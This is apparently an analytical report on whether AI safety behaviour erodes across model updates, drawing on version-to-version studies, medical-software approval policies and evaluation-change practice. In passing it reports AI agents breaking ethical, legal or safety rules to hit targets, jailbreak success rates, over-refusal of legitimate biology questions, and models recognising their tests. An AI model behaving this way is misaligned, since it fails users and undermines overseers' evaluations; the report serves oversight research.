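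The last column assumes that the random changes follow a normal distribution. The column matters if reviewers treat the worst result they have accepted as the new limit. That limit can only loosen, even if the behaviour has no tendency to get worse.

### What happens across successive versions

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 let us check which pattern real models follow. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of four families of small open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) with the same questions about truthfulness, bias and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8 points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2 points from sampling noise alone, and 47.5% of the changes were declines.

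If a strong constant bias were at work, a score that fell once would usually fall again. Fan and colleagues' published scores form 20 series of three generations each. Nine moved in the same direction twice and 11 reversed, close to the even split that independent changes would produce. Both of Qwen's safety scores did fall twice, and truthfulness fell by an average of 3.1 points per generation across the four families, mostly because of Qwen and Gemma. But with only two steps in each series, chance could easily produce declines like these.

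*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) provides a longer series of scores, measuring how evenly models treat matching requests from opposite political sides. OpenAI's models rose from 40.8% for GPT-4 to 64.7% for GPT-5, then fell to 52.1% for GPT-5.1 and 43.0% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 recovered to 57.2%, still worse than GPT-5. Grok's scores also rose and fell. Anthropic's Claude Opus models mostly improved, from 36.5% for Claude 3 Opus to 51.8% for Opus 4.7.

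Other changes were sudden. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave the same 141 prompts about biological research to three versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 then refused 76.6% of the legitimate requests, up from 32.9%, without refusing any more of the concerning ones. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), Mitra's attacks on Google's Gemma models succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. He ran each test only three times and does not claim statistical significance.

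A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of ChatGPT-5 that used the same model name in OpenAI's programming interface. In August 2025 harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one, but by October helpful ones were more common. Different teams ran the two tests, but that probably doesn't explain the change, because GPT-4o scored about the same in both.

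Comparisons of only two versions cannot show accumulation, but they show that a newer model is not always safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave agents performance targets that they could reach by breaking ethical, legal or safety rules. Across nine pairs of older and newer models, misconduct fell in five and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases. Misconduct rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Over the same interval, GPT became more politically consistent, so a model can improve on one behaviour while getting worse on another.

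Whether a model family appears to be getting safer can depend on the test. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave 726 hostile prompts to two generations of four model families. Harmful answers became more common from GPT and Claude but less common from Pixtral and Qwen. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often, which may account for part of the increase. Yet in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), GPT and Claude were the two families that improved steadily with each release.

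Some behaviours hardly changed. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama models complied with harmful requests less than 0.12% of the time across generations. A rate that low leaves little room for improvement, and the study followed only a few generations. There may also be a steady trend in models' values. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models' moral judgements differed more from those of a representative human sample as the models became more capable. However, it compared models from many companies, so it does not show that successive updates push any one family in that direction.

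None of these studies shows a safety behaviour getting steadily worse over many versions. The behaviours usually change irregularly, with occasional large jumps, and the clearest long trends are improvements. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that every release is slightly worse than the last.

Scores that rise and fall across AI updates don't count against normalization of deviance, because NASA's damage record was irregular too and gave its reviewers similarly mixed signals. Meanwhile, the amount of damage NASA would accept only increased. The studies above measured only the models, so finding out whether AI developers are normalizing deviance would require a similar record of what their reviewers were willing to approve.

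### Whether people overlook gradual change

Reviewers might also approve a gradual decline because they don't notice it. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested this idea with 76 participants. In each round, participants saw a photograph of a jar of pennies and an estimate of how much money it held. They could approve the estimate by signing a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%, and doing so earned them 4% of the estimate. One time in ten, a computer checked the answer and fined them $5 if they had approved a false estimate. Approving a false estimate of $14 was therefore worth about 6 cents on average.

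The jar always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round to the same level. Both groups then saw identical estimates for six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for the group that saw a sudden jump. In a second study, with 74 people, the figures were 43% and 12%. When these participants estimated the money themselves, the gradual group's average was $11.14 and the other group's was $10.23, which suggested that the slow rise had affected their own judgement.

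These results have not replicated. In February 2025 Bazerman posted a note on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report what they know about the data behind their joint papers. He had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies, which did not confirm the original result. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and that he had never had access to the raw data. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one failed replication of the paper and no successful ones.

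The experiment therefore should not count as evidence that gradual change deceives reviewers, although one failed replication does not prove that it never does. The NASA cases do not depend on this effect, because the engineers noticed the damage and persuaded themselves that it was acceptable.

### How well the idea holds outside NASA

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covers 33 studies from industries such as healthcare, oil and gas, aviation and rail. It excludes papers that dealt only with the shuttle disasters. Recurring themes included pressure to produce, weak leadership and a lack of bad consequences when people broke the rules.

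Some of the researchers observed people at work. Those who interviewed and watched train drivers in Australia found that on some journeys the drivers passed one cautionary signal after another without ever seeing a clear one, so the warnings had lost much of their meaning. But most of the literature consists of conceptual articles, accident reports and case studies, and 21 of the 33 studies used secondary data. Sedlar and colleagues did not rate the quality of the studies, only one person coded them, and nobody has tested the model they built from the results.

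Barkett and colleagues cite this review for "consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined", which is too strong. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, for example, but the normalization of risk appeared in only three. The review shows that experts in many industries find the concept useful for describing what went wrong, but not how often the process occurs or ends in an accident.

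This is also the main support for the objection that people recognize normalization only in hindsight. Researchers usually start with a disaster and trace the decisions that led to it, and after a disaster almost any earlier compromise can look like a warning. They have much less reason to study an organization that relaxed an overcautious rule and had no accident. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own three cases, which they say show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure".

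Researchers can do better with AI than is usually possible, because developers publish dated system cards and safety policies before anyone knows how their models will turn out. Researchers could decide now which changes would count as lowering a standard, record their predictions, and check them against later releases, including those that cause no harm.

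## Choosing the version an update is compared with

Suppose a model refuses 98% of a set of harmful requests. Reviewers approve an update if its refusal rate is no more than 2 percentage points below the reference version's, a limit called the non-inferiority margin. Each of the next ten updates lowers the rate by 1.5 points. If the reviewers compare each update with its predecessor, all ten pass and the rate falls to 83%, so the model complies with 17% of the harmful requests instead of 2%.

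Comparing every update with the original version prevents this. The first update, at 96.5%, is 1.5 points below the original and passes. The second, at 95%, is 3 points below the original, so the reviewers reject it.

A fixed reference can also be too lenient. Suppose another model started at 80% and later versions raised the rate to 95%. An update that drops the rate to 79% would still pass, because that is only 1 point below the original.

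Reviewers can avoid both problems by comparing an update with every version they have approved so far, and rejecting it if it is worse than any of them by more than the margin. On a single measure, this amounts to comparing it with the best approved version. The three rules give very different limits for a model whose approved versions scored 80%, 95% and then 93.5%:

| Rule | Score that sets the limit | Lowest refusal rate that passes |
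|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 80% | 78% |
| Latest version | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| All previous versions | 95% | 93% |

These examples treat the rates as exact, but reviewers see only a sample of a model's behaviour, so they need a statistical test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test, in which reviewers start by assuming that the new model is worse than the reference by at least the margin, and approve it only if the data rule this out.

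The size of the sample affects how much decline gets through. Suppose the reviewers try each version on a separate sample of 500 requests and use 95% confidence. They would approve the first update in the opening example, with its true loss of 1.5 points, only about 12% of the time. With 10,000 requests they would approve it about 70% of the time, because they could more often tell that the loss was under 2 points. Larger samples are still better, since with 500 requests the reviewers would also reject about 27% of updates that changed nothing. But as the test becomes more precise, the outcome depends more on the margin and the reference.

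### Bio-creep in drugs and medical software

Drug companies use non-inferiority trials when they need to show only that a new drug works about as well as an existing one, because it has some other advantage, such as a lower price. If each newly approved drug becomes the comparison for the next trial, effectiveness can decline from one drug to the next, which is called bio-creep. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming discussed this problem in a 2008 article on non-inferiority trials.

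Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether bio-creep could also happen with diagnostic software. They wanted rules that would let a company update such software without a separate regulatory review of every change. They concluded that the risk is higher than for drugs, because companies can change software quickly and easily.

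They call an update acceptable, relative to an earlier version, if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on any other by more than that measure's margin. In symbols, a change from version f to version g is acceptable if mₖ(g) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every measure k and mₖ(g) > mₖ(f) for at least one, where mₖ is the score on measure k and εₖ is the margin for that measure.

If refusal were the only measure, the requirement to improve on something would block every update in the opening example. But a new AI model usually improves on something, such as coding, and this would satisfy the requirement while refusals kept falling.

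A chain of acceptable updates can end in a version that is worse on every measure. Feng and colleagues simulated a diagnostic program with two measures: sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. The margin was 5 points for each. The proposed updates alternated between lowering sensitivity by 2.5 points while raising specificity by 1.25, and doing the reverse. Each update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Eight such updates would lower both by 5 points.

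### Testing against every approved version

Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies. One approves every update, and another approves none. Two compare each candidate with a single version, either the latest approved one or the original. The remaining two compare each candidate with all previously approved versions and also limit the number of mistakes.

Under one definition, an approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to at least one version approved before it. The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals within a window, such as the last 15 rounds of proposals. Because the definition covers all earlier versions, bio-creep counts as an error even when each step looks acceptable.

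To keep this count low, the reviewer tests a candidate against the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. With this order, the tests don't need to become stricter as the list of versions grows, because a bad candidate can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first test it should fail. If each test has a 1% chance of such an error, the chance of approving a bad candidate is at most 1%, however many versions there are.

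Mistakes also accumulate across candidates, so the reviewer works within an error budget. In the simulations, the budget was 0.2 expected bad approvals per window of 15 rounds. Testing a candidate uses part of the budget, which the reviewer gets back when the test drops out of the window. Spread evenly over 15 candidates, the budget would allow an error rate of about 1.3% for each, compared with 5% under the policies with a single reference. If the window were infinitely long, the reviewer would never get any of the budget back and would find it harder and harder to approve even good updates.

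The sixth policy lets the reviewer earn more budget when the software improves. An approved version becomes a new "benchmark" and adds to the budget if tests show that it is better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues reward benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable relative to each other.

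### What the simulations found

In one simulation, the candidates gradually deteriorated over 200 rounds, in the pattern described above. In another, which lasted 100 rounds, they improved for the first 15 and then alternated between declining and improving, switching every ten rounds. The counts below include the original version.

| Policy | Versions approved, deterioration | Final specificity, deterioration | Versions approved, alternation | Final specificity, alternation |
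|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.0 | 0.787 | 1.0 | 0.697 |
| Approve everything | Not reported | Not reported | 99.0 | 0.712 |
| Latest version | 9.9 | 0.719 | 3.7 | 0.801 |
| Fixed reference | 2.2 | 0.778 | 43.4 | 0.749 |
| All previous versions | 2.0 | 0.781 | 2.9 | 0.799 |
| All previous versions, with benchmarks | 1.9 | 0.782 | 2.9 | 0.799 |

Under gradual deterioration, specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719 when updates were compared with the latest version. It was still 0.781 when they were compared with all approved versions, and almost as high when they were compared with the fixed reference.

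The results reversed when candidates alternately declined and improved. The original version was weak, so reviewers who always compared candidates with it approved about 43 versions, many of them worse than the one already in use. Comparing candidates with the latest version gave the best result, slightly ahead of comparing them with all previous versions, because its tests did not have to share a small error budget.

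Real language models look more like the alternating case, since their safety scores tend to rise and fall irregularly from version to version. Comparing an update with the latest version is therefore not always dangerous. It is most dangerous when each update gives up a little on one measure to gain on another.

Comparing a candidate with all previous versions delays real improvements. In a simulation where every candidate was much better than the version in use, specificity averaged 0.753 over the run under this policy, compared with 0.770 under the latest-version rule and 0.790 when reviewers approved everything. All three ended at about 0.80, so the policy mostly delayed the improvement. With a medical test, patients would continue to receive worse diagnoses during that delay.

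The policy also failed when the relative performance of different versions kept changing. In that simulation, every candidate was worse than the current version on average but better at certain moments, and reviewers approved some at those moments. Specificity ended at 0.632, compared with 0.772 for never updating. The difference was smaller on average, at 0.687 compared with 0.711, because scores rose and fell throughout.

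Feng and colleagues ran each simulation only 50 times. A policy with no bad approvals in 50 runs could still produce one in up to about 6% of runs, at 95% confidence. They also designed the deteriorating candidates to provoke bio-creep, so the results show that it can happen but not how often it would with real software. They concluded that no policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating, and suggested that experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with automatic rules for the updates in between.

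### When users or patients change

Keeping an old version is not always safe, because the people it serves may change. To address this, Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, runs several approval strategies side by side, from cautious to permissive, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The software can also decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty. If the population changes by only a limited amount at each step, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a margin.

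None of the four fixed strategies she simulated was best in every setting. Repeated statistical tests worked well with a stable population but badly when the population shifted after each approval. The adaptive method matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four settings, provided it had 12 strategies to choose from.

Feng also applied the method to ten years of intensive-care records, using models that predicted which patients would die in hospital. The error measure for an unchanged model rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every retrained model immediately gave the lowest average error, 0.075, while the adaptive method and repeated tests both stayed around 0.08. The two more cautious approaches were slightly less accurate and prevented no visible harm, although nobody could have known that in advance.

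The guarantee depends on an absolute threshold, the penalty for declining, and not on any earlier version of the software. It also requires knowing the correct answers for a sample of recent cases in every period. A hospital eventually learns which patients died, but a chatbot's developer may never find out whether its advice was good.

### Approval rules for language models

Some AI agents now rewrite their own prompts or tools and keep a change if it raises their score on a small test. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) found this unreliable. Small language models repeatedly edited their own instructions and tried each edit on the same 40 maths problems. In a set-up with one real improvement available, 30–42% of the changes they kept did not help on new problems, and 10–33% made the agent worse. In a second set-up, with no real improvement available and random variation in the answers, the agents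 adopted 13 to 21 useless or harmful changes per run, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points.

The proposed remedy still compares each edit with the current version, but requires strong evidence of improvement. The test works like a series of bets on the problems that exactly one of the two versions solves. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time the new version wins, and halves each time the current version wins. The agent adopts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the edit is no better than the current version, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. In the set-up with one real improvement, the agents adopted that change and nothing else.

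Requiring each update to improve on the current version removes the cause of bio-creep, at least on a single measure. If each version really is better than the last, the tenth must be better than the first, so the latest version is a safe reference. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise requires a modified agent to earn a higher expected reward than the current one. The drawback is that a developer can't release a version that is cheaper or faster but performs no better.

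Errors can still accumulate, because the 5% limit applies to each decision separately. An agent that tests 40 useless edits could expect to adopt as many as two. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead set one error budget for the system's whole lifetime. With a budget of 5%, one of their schedules allows an error rate of 2.5% for the first test and about 0.05% for the tenth. The total never exceeds 5%, however many tests follow, but later improvements become much harder to detect. A test at the 5% level detected one size of improvement 29% of the time, compared with 5% of the time at the level allowed for the tenth test.

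Their experiments on a numerical solver, synthetic data and an image classifier give only modest support for a lifetime budget. On the solver, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that did not help when a quick screening test was the only check. No run did so under the lifetime budget, but testing each change separately at 5% also avoided every error and used fewer resources. In the synthetic runs, the budget reduced errors from 3–4% of runs to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the systems performed slightly worse because they missed useful updates. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds a fixed error budget into a coding agent that may change only a small add-on and its harness, not the underlying model.

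Companies often want to approve updates that are no better, so a rule that tolerates small losses is more practical than one that requires improvement. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proposes such a rule for models that give definite answers, such as classifiers. When two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so people need to check only the questions on which the models disagree. If they disagree on fewer than 2% of questions, the new model can't be more than 2 percentage points less accurate, so a rule that tolerates a 2-point loss can approve it without anyone checking answers. In tests on real pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates passed this way.

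Balachandran spreads one error budget over an unlimited series of updates and argues that this rules out bio-creep. It does so only in the sense that it limits the chance that reviewers ever wrongly conclude that an update is within the tolerance. In the opening example, all ten updates were within 2 points of their predecessors, so reviewers would be correct each time and refusals would still fall to 83%.

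To limit the total loss, reviewers could divide the amount they will accept among the updates. If they can accept 5 points over ten updates, each gets a margin of half a point. But in Balachandran's method the number of answers people must check grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin ten times smaller needs about 100 times as many checks. Comparing the new version directly with the original, using the full 5 points, usually takes less checking, though versions that are far apart give different answers more often, which adds to the work.

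### Measuring drift directly

Direct comparison also gave a clearer result in *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026), which studied updates meant to change behaviour. Before training, the developer declares which requests the update should affect. Reviewers then run the old and new models on other requests and count how often the answers change. They do not need to know the correct answers, because the test measures only change.

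The researchers gave two open models, Qwen and Llama, four updates in a row, covering medicine, law, news classification and a set of edited facts. With ordinary training, 19.0% of Qwen's answers and 41.1% of Llama's had changed outside all the declared areas. When the researchers added a training penalty for departing from the previous model's answers on ordinary questions, the figures fell to 4.3% and 5.8%.

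With that penalty, the limits proved for each update added up to 12.0% for Qwen and 17.6% for Llama. Comparing the final model directly with the original gave much tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. The sum grows with every update even if some changes cancel out, so with an allowance of 5% per update, it reaches 100% after about 20 updates and no longer proves anything.

A model can drift in this sense without getting worse. A medical update to Qwen changed 9.9% of answers on other subjects, yet accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points. A reviewer would have missed nearly all of the change by looking only at the average score, but could not have told from the amount of change alone that it was slightly beneficial.

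### What does not carry over from medical software

Diagnostic software may have two main measures, while a language model's evaluation suite can have dozens. Suppose a suite has 50 independent measures, and an unchanged model has a 95% chance of passing each one. It would pass all 50 only about 8% of the time. The requirement to improve on at least one measure also becomes almost meaningless, because a model with a 5% chance of appearing better on each measure through luck has a 92% chance of appearing better on at least one.

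Comparison with all previous versions is also stricter when there are many measures, because the candidate must come close to the best score ever achieved on each, even if no single version achieved them all. Updates often involve trade-offs between measures. In *RobuNFR* (2025), newer versions of several models traded correct code against qualities such as readability and reliability.

Averaging the measures does not solve the problem, because an average can hide a large change in one area. One factual update in Usama and Qadir's experiments changed only 5.3% of Qwen's answers outside the update's declared area, but about 90% of its answers to closely related questions. A more workable approach is to choose a few critical measures in advance, such as compliance with the most dangerous requests, and apply the strict rule to each separately. Reviewers can then weigh gains and losses on the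 rest.

Many language-model tests also have no ground truth. Reviewers often rely on a judge model to grade open-ended answers, and its standards can change too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared old and new versions of several models as essay graders and found that every update changed how severely they marked. An unchanged chatbot could seem to improve because its judge had become more lenient. Balachandran's guarantees exclude judged answers because two models can no longer simply agree or disagree on them.

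An unchanged model does not always give the same answer. When Usama and Qadir varied the number of requests that unchanged models processed at once, the content of 11–21% of the chat responses changed, according to a judge model. No update could meet even a 10% limit on such changes. Their method works for multiple-choice answers and similar decisions, but not yet for ordinary conversation.

Finally, developers often change behaviour on purpose. Suppose a model refuses many legitimate questions about biology, and its developer wants to correct this. A reviewer who requires the update to match the old refusal rate would reject the correction. A higher score is always better in diagnosis, but the right refusal rate depends on the requests.

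### When to replace the reference

Feng and colleagues' benchmark rule is a good starting point. It replaces the reference only with an approved version that tests have shown to be better. In the opening example, the developer could release the 96.5% version, but the 98% version would remain the reference. For the model that rose from 80% to 95%, the 95% version would become the reference, and the lowest passing rate would rise from 78% to 93%. An approved version that tests have shown only to be "no worse" never becomes the reference, so small tolerated losses can't accumulate.

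Reviewers should run both the reference and the candidate on the same new tests, instead of relying on the reference's old score. If the reference was chosen because it had the best of many noisy scores, luck probably raised that score a little, and later candidates should not have to match it.

An intended change in behaviour can also justify a new reference, but only for the requests it concerns, and the old reference should still apply to all others. The developer has to describe those requests before training, because a description written afterwards could include whatever had changed. Usama and Qadir have the developer publish a digital fingerprint of the description in advance, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The description must also cover a reasonably small share of requests, because the exceptions from many updates could together cover most of what a model does. For ordinary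 updates in their experiments, developers would have had to include 19–40% of all requests to keep unexpected changes elsewhere below 5%.

When the test or judge model changes, reviewers should run the old reference again rather than discard it. Wu and colleagues note that approval under one evaluation rule does not justify approval under another, and that restarting the error budget without a separate argument breaks the original guarantee. Reviewers should also rerun the old reference when users start asking for different things. If it performs badly on current requests, they may need a new one, which they should choose after a full review against absolute thresholds. A candidate's failure against the old reference is not enough to justify replacing it, nor is a competitor's release of a less cautious model.

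To make these comparisons, the developer must keep the reference version in working order, including its system prompt, tools and harness. Saved scores cover only the tests already run, so the developer needs a working copy to run new ones.

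## Keeping test results comparable when the tests change

Even with a good reference version, a reviewer can compare two models fairly only if the test measures the same thing for both. Developers often revise their tests, and a revised test can make a worse model look better.

A score can change for four reasons. The model may have changed, which is what the reviewer wants to know. The test items may have become easier or harder. The grader, whether a person, a program or a judge model, may have become stricter or more lenient. The test conditions may have changed, including the system prompt, the tools, the harness and the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. For example, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service than without it. A reviewer who compared its score with the prompt to an older model's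 score without one would attribute the prompt's effect to the model. If all four change in one release, the reviewer can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in scores without running more tests.

### Why developers replace their tests

Developers usually replace a test because it is saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely to 99.78% of the harmful requests in Anthropic's standard test, and the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* called that result saturated. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of safeguards with Opus 4.6. Scores on a harder test can't be compared with 99.78% on the old one. The old test is still of some use because it can show a decline, but only a large one is easy to detect. If a model fails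 on about 2 requests in 1,000, a reviewer would notice a rise to 20 but could easily mistake a rise to 4 for chance.

Tests also lose their value when their questions and answers leak, because a model may learn them in training or an agent with web access may look them up during the test. Developers also change their tests when models gain new abilities. For Opus 5, Anthropic added two cybersecurity tests and a test of longer conversations about elections. Developers need new tests, too, when models learn to recognize the old ones.

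These are good reasons, but each change interrupts a series of scores. If a behaviour was slowly getting worse, the record of that decline ends with the old test, and the new test's baseline comes from a model that has already declined.

A test that stays in use can reveal a decline across model versions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* traces Anthropic's results on a standard bias test, in which some questions have a clear answer and others do not. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 88% to 81% and then to 72% across recent versions. When Opus 4.8 got one wrong, it almost always replied that the answer could not be determined. Its bias scores stayed close to zero, so the problem was excessive caution. If Anthropic had replaced the test after the first drop, readers could not have seen the second.

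### What comparisons were lost

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed several changes that affect comparisons:

| Change | Anthropic's wording | Comparison lost or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, from its card for Opus 5 | "we consider it saturated" | Opus 5 with earlier models on that test |
| It recalculated its index of overall capability | New values "do not exactly match" those in earlier reports | Index values taken from different cards |
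| It stopped using a suite of AI research tasks to judge a risk threshold | "our risk threshold analysis no longer relies on them" | The model's test scores with the threshold |
| Anthropic re-marked Sonnet 4.6's answers on BrowseComp, a test of web research | "Only the best-scoring single-agent config was re-verified" | The best set-up with the other single-agent set-ups |

Some of these losses are small. Anthropic kept three other cybersecurity tests from earlier cards, so readers could still compare Opus 5 with older models. The changes in the index were well within its margin of error. On BrowseComp, an improved program for detecting cheating found nine more "unintended solutions", which lowered the best single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

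The change to the AI research threshold matters more. Anthropic had used the suite to rule out danger, reasoning that a model that failed the tasks probably could not speed up AI research very much. Opus 5 exceeded the top human performance thresholds on all but two tasks, so the suite could no longer rule out that danger. Anthropic was already relying on staff opinion for much of this judgement. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its judgement of Opus 4.6 in February primarily on a survey of 16 employees. For Opus 5 in July, Anthropic said the most significant factor was that its staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Anthropic also cited its capability index and internal measures of research speed, which it published only in part.

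People who use a model for real work can notice weaknesses that short tests miss. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Anthropic then asked the models to plan a 24-hour protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one run of Opus 5 delivered 17 and the other delivered none. Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable than Mythos 5 for developing new biological weapons, partly because of this result. The difference is large, but it comes from only one run of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 5.

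Opinions are also hard to compare over time. An employee who called a model far from replacing a researcher in February may mean something else by "far" in July, after months of working with better models. Anthropic could check for this by having staff reassess the same saved work from an older model in each survey. With a survey of only 16 people, even if they were a random sample and all agreed, up to about 17% of their colleagues could disagree, at 95% confidence.

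Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that Anthropic was proceeding "on the basis of vibes". He argued that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that the model has the ability or accept that better tests were needed. This is a sensible rule for a safety threshold, because without it a developer could treat failed tests as evidence of safety and disregard passed ones.

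### The 1986 reading anomaly

Educational testers learned how misleading a changed test can be from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of US students since 1969. In 1986, 9- and 17-year-olds scored far lower in reading than students of the same ages had in 1984. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, found the drops "unbelievable" and thought everyone would have noticed a real decline that large. The scores of 13-year-olds looked normal, and test publishers and state officials had seen no similar decline on other tests.

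NAEP's staff looked for errors in the sampling, the statistics and the questions, and considered whether the Challenger explosion, which happened on a day of testing, had upset some students. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out several of these explanations but could not estimate from existing data how much the changes to the test had mattered. According to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988), a government panel suspected that two of these changes had hurt weaker students: they took the test 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and answered more background questions. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as less use of phonics.

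To settle the matter, NAEP gave both the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to students in 1988. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that reading had declined only slightly by 1986 and recovered by 1988. Most of the apparent drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, although they did not fully understand the results. Their report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Zwick (1992) attributed part of the apparent drop to changes in the order and context of the questions.

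NAEP reused old questions in 1986, but that was not enough to keep its results comparable. An AI developer who reuses old test items should also keep the same surrounding prompt, grader and settings, and the same item order if the model sees several at once.

NAEP's other mistake was to run the two versions side by side only after the strange results appeared. When it next changed the procedures for its long-term reading and mathematics tests, in 2003–04, it ran the old and new procedures in parallel (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). The results differed by just a few points, and NAEP was able to continue the series.

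Haertel, who chaired the 1988 panel, warned at the time that a test is of little use if people look for other explanations whenever a result surprises them. An AI review team that blames the test for every bad score will approve a declining model as readily as a team that never questions its tests. Running both versions of the test from the start protects against both mistakes.

### Linking two editions of a test

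Testing specialists use "equating" for the methods that keep scores from different editions of a test on the same scale, and "linking" for relating scores on different tests. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists several ways to collect data for this. In one common design, one group of students takes the old edition, another takes the new edition, and both answer a shared set of questions called anchor items. Scores on the anchor items show how far the groups differ in ability, and the rest of the difference in scores reflects the difficulty of the editions.

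With AI, the two groups are two versions of a model. Suppose a developer tested the previous version on an old suite and tests the new version on a new suite of 500 items, 100 of which are anchor items from the old suite. The figures are invented percentages of correct answers.

| | Old suite | Anchor items | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last version | 90 | 90 | Not run |
| New version | Not run | 86 | 92 |

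The overall score rose from 90% to 92%, but the score on the 100 anchor items, which both versions answered, fell from 90% to 86%. The new version got 460 of the 500 items right, including 86 anchor items, so it answered 374 of the 400 new items correctly, or 93.5%. If the previous version is also 4 points better on the new items, it would have scored about 96% on the new suite. In that case, the easier items raised the score by 6 points and the model's decline lowered it by 4, which produced the 2-point gain the developer saw.

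But the last version might not be better on the new items. The developer can find out by running it on the new suite. A score of 96 would confirm that the new version is worse. A score of 85 would mean that the last version got about 84% of the new items right, almost 10 points less than the new version. The reviewer would then have to weigh the new version's gain on what the new items test against its loss on what the old ones test.

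This check is easier to do with AI models than with students. A student who takes both editions of a test may get tired or learn from the first, but a developer can run a stored model on both repeatedly if it clears the model's memory between runs.

The number of anchor items also matters. The fall from 90 to 86 could mean that the new version failed 7 items that the last one passed and passed 3 that the last one failed. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. With 1,000 anchor items, the same proportions would give a split of 70 to 30, and chance would produce one at least that uneven less than one time in 10,000.

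Anthropic did something similar when it introduced a harder variant of a task on speeding up AI training. It gave both variants to Mythos 5 and Opus 5. On the old one, Opus 5 averaged a speed-up of 68.5 times, slightly less than Mythos 5's 69.6. On the new one, Opus 5 was well ahead, at 14.2 times against 8.4. Anthropic reported no result for Opus 4.7 on the harder variant, so results on that variant can be compared only as far back as Mythos 5.

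### When the grader changes

Every update to the essay graders in *LLM Judges as Raters* shifted scores, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Two of the five new graders were more lenient and three were stricter. The switch from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 made the largest difference and would have lowered a school's average by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well as before.

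The study removed this false decline with 100 essays that people had already scored. It measured how far each judge's average was from the human average and corrected for the difference. The remaining error averaged 0.1 point and was within 13 points in 95% of trials. Having both judges score the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change required about 100.

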